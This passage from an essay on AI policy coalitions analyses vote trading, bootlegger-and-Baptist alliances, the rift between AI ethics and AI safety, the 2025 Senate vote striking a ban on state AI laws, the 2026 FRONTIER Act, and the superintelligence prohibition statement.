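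The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. If only one pair in ten had shared priorities to begin with, agreement on the trade-off would raise the probability of shared priorities to 44 per cent. That is a large increase, but the pair would still probably have different priorities.

### Trading votes and sharing enemies

People sometimes vote for a policy because of what they will get in return. Suppose audits are already law, the legislature has time for two more bills, and neither of the groups in the example can pass anything alone. Group A can vote for compute limits if group B votes for job insurance. Each group then gets its favourite policy and scores 10 in total from the two bills, when it would otherwise get nothing. Group A would accept the trade even if it thought compute limits were harmful enough to score −2, because it would still gain 7 overall. Someone who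 saw only its vote for compute limits might wrongly conclude that it feared losing control of AI.

Vote trading differs from an incompletely theorized agreement because one side may not want the policy at all. If job insurance failed, group A would have no reason to keep supporting compute limits. Companies offer a similar trade if they would accept a strong federal safety law only in exchange for freedom from state hiring rules. Rawls thought that unity based on political bargaining was only apparent, because it lasts only while circumstances keep the parties' interests aligned.

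A common opponent can also unite people with different priorities. Stix and Maas describe how technical and social scientists joined in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The scientists agreed on concrete policy goals and stayed in contact with officials and with Soviet colleagues. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

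Stix and Maas present this as a success for cooperation, and it was one. But agreeing to stop something is easier than agreeing on what to do instead. If Congress considered a bill that banned all state regulation of AI, supporters of Colorado's rules on automated decisions and supporters of California's law on catastrophic risks would both oppose it. Their alliance could be sincere and effective. But if they won, each side would keep the law it already had, without having to decide which law deserved more money for enforcement.

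### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some supporters of a rule expect to make money from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave a name to their alliance with people who support the rule for moral reasons. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

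Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter. The Baptists give politicians a moral reason to act, and the bootleggers help pay for the politics. The two groups' interests differ on details. A Baptist might also want to ban drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would oppose that because he wants fewer competitors and just as many customers.

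His best example is a 1977 American clean-air law that required expensive equipment called scrubbers at every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to the high-sulphur coal mines of the eastern United States. A rule that limited emissions and let companies choose how to comply would not have protected those mines, because power companies could have bought low-sulphur coal from the West instead.

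Fortune (2023) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen applied the same idea to AI regulation. He compared it to Prohibition, when devout Christians sincerely blamed alcohol for America's moral decline and gangsters got rich by selling it illegally. The comparison is a fair warning about large AI companies that ask for regulation. But Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so he may have a financial interest in fewer rules.

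In this analogy, people with near-term concerns and people with long-term concerns are both Baptists. They may disagree about which harm is worse, but neither group needs to profit from the law. The law's details can help identify the supporters who do. Suppose a government proposes a $10 million licence for training any AI model. The fee would be 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Someone who feared catastrophe could accept an exemption for start-ups whose models were too weak to be dangerous, but a large company that wanted fewer competitors would have a reason to resist it.

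A commercial motive doesn't prove that a rule is bad. A law requiring sprinklers in hotels can save lives even if sprinkler manufacturers lobbied for it. Legislators still have to judge what the rule would do, and they should look especially carefully at any detail that only the companies asked for.

### Refusing to ally

Some people reject an alliance even when they agree with part of its programme. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, helped write a well-known critique of large language models that the 2023 pause letter cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed two years earlier. They rejected the letter anyway because they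 thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures.

They objected mainly to the letter's priorities. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, said the letter "asserts a set of priorities and a narrative" that benefits supporters of the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

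Sætra and Danaher report that Bender has also said people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Gebru has linked that focus to an ideology grounded in eugenics. In a post that OODA Loop quotes, Bender says she dislikes the word "schism" because it implies that the two groups were once a single whole. Bristow and colleagues describe AI ethics and AI safety as overlapping communities, which is compatible with her point, since two groups can share members without ever having been one.

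The objection is that an alliance strengthens an agenda Bender and Gebru reject, even if it produces a good law. Joint campaigns give their members publicity, credibility and access to officials, which they can use to push for the next law. Sunstein mentions the related problem that people who agree on an outcome may each try to write their own reasons into the law. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people mention the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. For example, an AI company could mention bias in the introduction to a safety plan that deals only with bioweapons.

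Using the scores from the earlier example, suppose that if group A joined group B's campaign for audits, the next bill would be 20 percentage points more likely to be compute limits instead of job insurance. Group A values job insurance at 8 more than compute limits, so joining would lower its expected score by 1.6. It values audits at 6, so it should join only if its support makes an audit law at least 27 percentage points more likely. If it thought compute limits were harmful and scored them at −9, its support would have to make an audit law at least 60 percentage points more likely. Few endorsements make that much difference, so a group that believes the other side's agenda is harmful can reasonably refuse to help with a law that both sides want.

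Sætra and Danaher see a "perhaps slim" possibility that critics like Bender and Gebru could agree to a limited truce with people who fear extinction, so that both could pursue a few shared aims, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI. People less hostile to each other might form a broader alliance to pass laws on both sets of risks while politicians are willing to act. Stix and Maas add that if the two sides stay apart, politicians may treat researchers who quarrel in public as rival interest groups, and people with worse ideas, such as treating AI as an arms race, may organise faster.

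Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,550 research papers and found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend "critical bridging", in which the two groups work together on shared problems and are open about their remaining disagreements. The groups could, for instance, hold structured debates or design tests of AI models together. These shared concerns suggest where joint work might start, though researchers can study the same problem and still want different laws.

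If the two sides are open about their disagreements, it is harder for either to claim the other's support for its whole agenda. That answers part of the objection, but a joint campaign can still give both sides more influence. Anyone who objects to that can support the policy separately. Gebru and her co-authors endorsed watermarks in the same statement that rejected the pause letter, so a legislator seeking support for a watermarking law could have cited both the statement and the letter.

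## What recent alliances on AI policy show

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Campaigners for children, workers, consumers and states' rights had all opposed the ban. They could defeat it without agreeing on what an AI law should contain, but that question became harder to avoid when Congress began drafting federal rules.

### The vote against a ban on state laws

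A proposed moratorium would have made states stop enforcing their AI laws or give up their share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

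Opponents of the ban had different reasons. The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reports that Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wanted to protect children from unregulated AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, defended state laws on worker protection and discrimination. A handful of Republican senators broke with their colleagues over deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The committee's announcement names no group concerned mainly with catastrophe, though hundreds of organisations and officials signed letters and statements against the ban. Groups concerned mainly with catastrophe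 were prominent in the same dispute a year later.

The alliance nearly lost. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy, reached a deal with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). The deal would have shortened the ban to five years and allowed state laws protecting children online and artists' voices, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell replied that the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Blackburn withdrew a day after making the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban completely.

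Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban wanted states to regulate AI. Even Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

### The same groups and the next bills

Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put the ban in the annual defence bill, according to Tech Oversight (2025). The AFL-CIO (2025) objected on behalf of nearly 15 million workers, and Congress left the ban out. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

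Eight days later, Blackburn proposed writing Trump's order into law. Her bill would create "one rulebook" to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She had helped save the state laws in July, apparently because the ban did too little for children and musicians, not because she thought states should be in charge. A governor who opposed the ban to defend states' rights would have much less reason to like her bill.

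In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that federal rules would have superseded the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. On paper, the draft would therefore have limited state laws on catastrophic risks more directly than state laws on AI in hiring.

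Groups concerned about long-term risks and groups concerned about near-term ones both opposed the bipartisan draft of a federal AI bill that would restrict state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on AI safety, called the restriction a "generational mistake". Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter from more than 130 organisations, including a large service workers' union. They complained of pornographic deepfakes, chatbots that push minors towards suicide, and AI that makes decisions about health and jobs (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)). The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's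 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

They disagreed about the rest of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked its attention to loss of control and its use of licensed private auditors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the measures would fall short without federal staff to enforce them. The two union presidents called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry.

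Obernolte and Trahan rewrote part of the draft in seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not add their own catastrophic-risk requirements on those subjects, but they would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

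This change divided the opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. The office's *What They're Saying* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it the best AI safety bill that any legislature had seen. ARI welcomed the changes but still objected. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the restriction on states would begin at once and never expire, while the market for auditors would take years to set up. If that took two years, companies could face neither new state rules nor working federal audits during that time. ARI also wanted a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

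Trahan's office quoted no unions among the bill's supporters. That doesn't prove that unions opposed the bill, but they had less reason to care about it than about the June draft, which would have created a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs and recommend ways to reduce unemployment. The FRONTIER Act updated only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, and the duties its sponsors describe are all about models. Steinhauser had suggested a similar order in February, when he urged Congress to pass a different bill on AI standards and "follow it up" with legislation for workers and families (Office of Senator Young, 2026). People most concerned about unemployment might want Congress to start with the legislation for workers.

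On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of another version, which would make federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. This addresses Carson's complaint that the June draft turned a floor into a ceiling. It also gives up much of the uniformity that *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) had presented as a purpose of the bill.

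### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

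The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported at the launch that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed.

Several supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence gave their reasons in the announcement *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited a significant chance of human extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, thought the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". Johnnie Moore,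 an evangelical leader, considered superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary.

Daron Acemoglu also signed, four years after telling newspaper readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence. His signature doesn't show that he now considers superintelligence a bigger concern than unemployment. He still thinks AI that can do nearly everything people do is distant, so he would lose little from a ban on developing it, and the ban might push companies towards the tools for workers that he prefers. The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties alongside extinction, so he could have signed for the reasons he has always given.

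Signatories have different reasons to care about the two conditions for lifting the ban. Someone who feared only extinction could accept superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe, but a signatory worried about mass unemployment would need the second condition, because a perfectly controllable system could still take almost every job. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. If laboratories met that demand, he might support going ahead while Moore still objected.

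A legislator would also have to decide what to prohibit. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, but the statement's introduction refers to "essentially all" of them. A system that outperformed everyone at 60 of 100 tasks would be banned under the first definition but not the second.

*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, argues that the signatories didn't need a specific policy because they aimed to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose building superintelligence under present conditions would know how many others do. That aim is reasonable, and more precise wording might have lost some signatures. But without a specific policy, the signatories have no shared position on an actual bill. The FRONTIER Act contains an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic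 risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Apart from that power, Carson complains, the Act would let developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. One signatory could welcome the Act as a first step and another could reject it as far too weak, and both would be consistent with what they signed.

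### What the public supports

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development of AI, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't establish this, because some of that 95 per cent may have been undecided or wanted only modest rules. The 64 per cent figure is the better measure, though the Institute was campaigning for the policy when it released the poll.

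These figures measure support for policies, not which risk people put first. A poll in which people also ranked the risks could show how far the two answers differ. Suppose 64 per cent supported the delay but only 20 per cent ranked loss of control first. At least 44 per cent would then support the delay while ranking another risk higher. That pattern is plausible because warnings about jobs and children mobilised people more than warnings about extinction in the earlier experiment, but the Institute's published percentages can't confirm it.

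### Two forecasts and a shared list

In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, wrote a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect abrupt change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and the Project's scenario *AI 2027* had both appeared that April. Some of the writers had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

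In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues list eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The table shows some of what they agreed on and what they left open.

| Subject | Shared view | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
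| Arrival of strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | The AI 2027 writers' middle estimates run from 2030 to 2035; Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI's goals | Nobody can yet make them reliably match people's values, so treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards would still work on AI far more capable than people |
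| Important decisions | Current AI should not control critical systems on its own | Whether people could safely hand over such decisions later |
| AI that improves AI | Dangerous if it happens in secret | Whether it would lead to rapid gains or stall for lack of real-world data |

They also agreed on policies. Developers would have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors would examine models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers would get stronger legal protection, and governments would get more technical experts. This list is much closer to a bill than the superintelligence statement is, although it gives no deadlines or penalties. Obernolte and Trahan later included disclosure and audits in the FRONTIER Act but, as ARI noted, left out a channel for whistleblowers.

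The eleven points don't cover open-weight models, which the two groups had clashed over. Narayanan and Kapoor were still arguing against restrictions on these models in 2026. Both groups can support audits because audits are useful whether AI improves slowly or quickly. Support for restricting open-weight models depends much more on how soon someone expects superintelligence.

The essay has an advantage over most alliances because its writers identified what could end their agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or lost its usefulness. On Christiano's estimates, that could happen well before 2029. But the essay is weak evidence about larger political alliances, because a few researchers wrote it voluntarily and none had to give up funding or explain a compromise to union members.

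### Present harms first

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, shows that an organisation can take a risk seriously without putting it first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI poses long-term risks and that future people matter. Their organisation nevertheless concentrates on harms that exist now or will soon, such as discrimination, election misinformation from chatbots, and poor conditions for the workers who train AI.

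Loi and colleagues object to the way some longtermists calculate. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, no violation of living people's rights can ever outweigh it. They add that the 1 per cent is a personal judgement, not an observed frequency. They also suspect that such calculations give too much weight to dangers with a short, simple cause, though they admit that this needs more research. In their view, rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any existential threat, and this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI.

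They go too far in saying that genuine dialogue is impossible until the other side abandons this method. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending to prevent catastrophe counted only the benefits to Americans already alive, and Christiano's warning is about the next three years. A person could reject every calculation about distant generations and still make preventing an AI takeover the top priority. The objection is much stronger against people whose priorities do depend on those generations.

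Loi and colleagues also point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed to AI safety research. The funder also spends money on malaria, which suggests that most of the $336 million would probably not have gone to work on discrimination instead.

AlgorithmWatch's position is still compatible with shared laws. It writes that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance", so it could support audits of those models alongside people who fear extinction. That support would not necessarily mean its priorities had changed.

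### Researchers who rarely write together

People with different priorities who seldom work together have fewer chances to draft anything in detail. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg used co-authorship to measure how often researchers with different priorities work together. The study selected papers using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Only 609 of the 6,442 papers (9.5 per cent) used terms from both lists.

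Collaboration between the two groups was also somewhat lower than chance would predict. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the study shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random across the same network, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

The connection between safety and ethics seems to depend on a few people, but mostly because of how AI researchers collaborate in general. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, and shuffling the safety and ethics labels reduced that share only to 52.9 per cent.

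Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. Many researchers therefore touch on both subjects, though most collaborations stay within one field. The study covers conference papers and leaves out most policy work, so it can't show whether the two groups sign the same letters or lobby for the same bills. Its findings are consistent with joint design being difficult, but they don't explain what happened in Congress.

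### Stopping a law and writing one

The alliances have been better at blocking laws than at designing them. Congress dropped the ban on state laws twice in 2025, and the sponsors of the 2026 draft narrowed their restriction and then proposed to let stricter state laws survive. States have increasingly regulated AI despite Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after that.

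A new law is harder to agree on because every group has to accept the same text. If five groups decided independently and each had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a draft, all five would accept it only about a third of the time.

The evidence for a general pattern is only moderate, however. Most bills fail regardless of who supports them, so one stalled bill in Congress is weak evidence about the alliance behind it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, less than 12 per cent, became law. The victories aren't independent, since many of the same people fought each time, and the first might have been a defeat if Blackburn had kept to her deal. The alliance also had some success in designing legislation. Criticism from its members changed the June draft considerably,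 and the revised version won over at least one former opponent.

A better test will come in January 2027, when a new Congress meets and sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished bills. Democrats will have a majority in the House, so Trahan may need Republican votes there less than she did in July. Sixteen days after the midterm elections, she proposed letting stricter state laws survive. That timing fits the idea that the earlier compromise depended partly on who held power, though it may be a coincidence.
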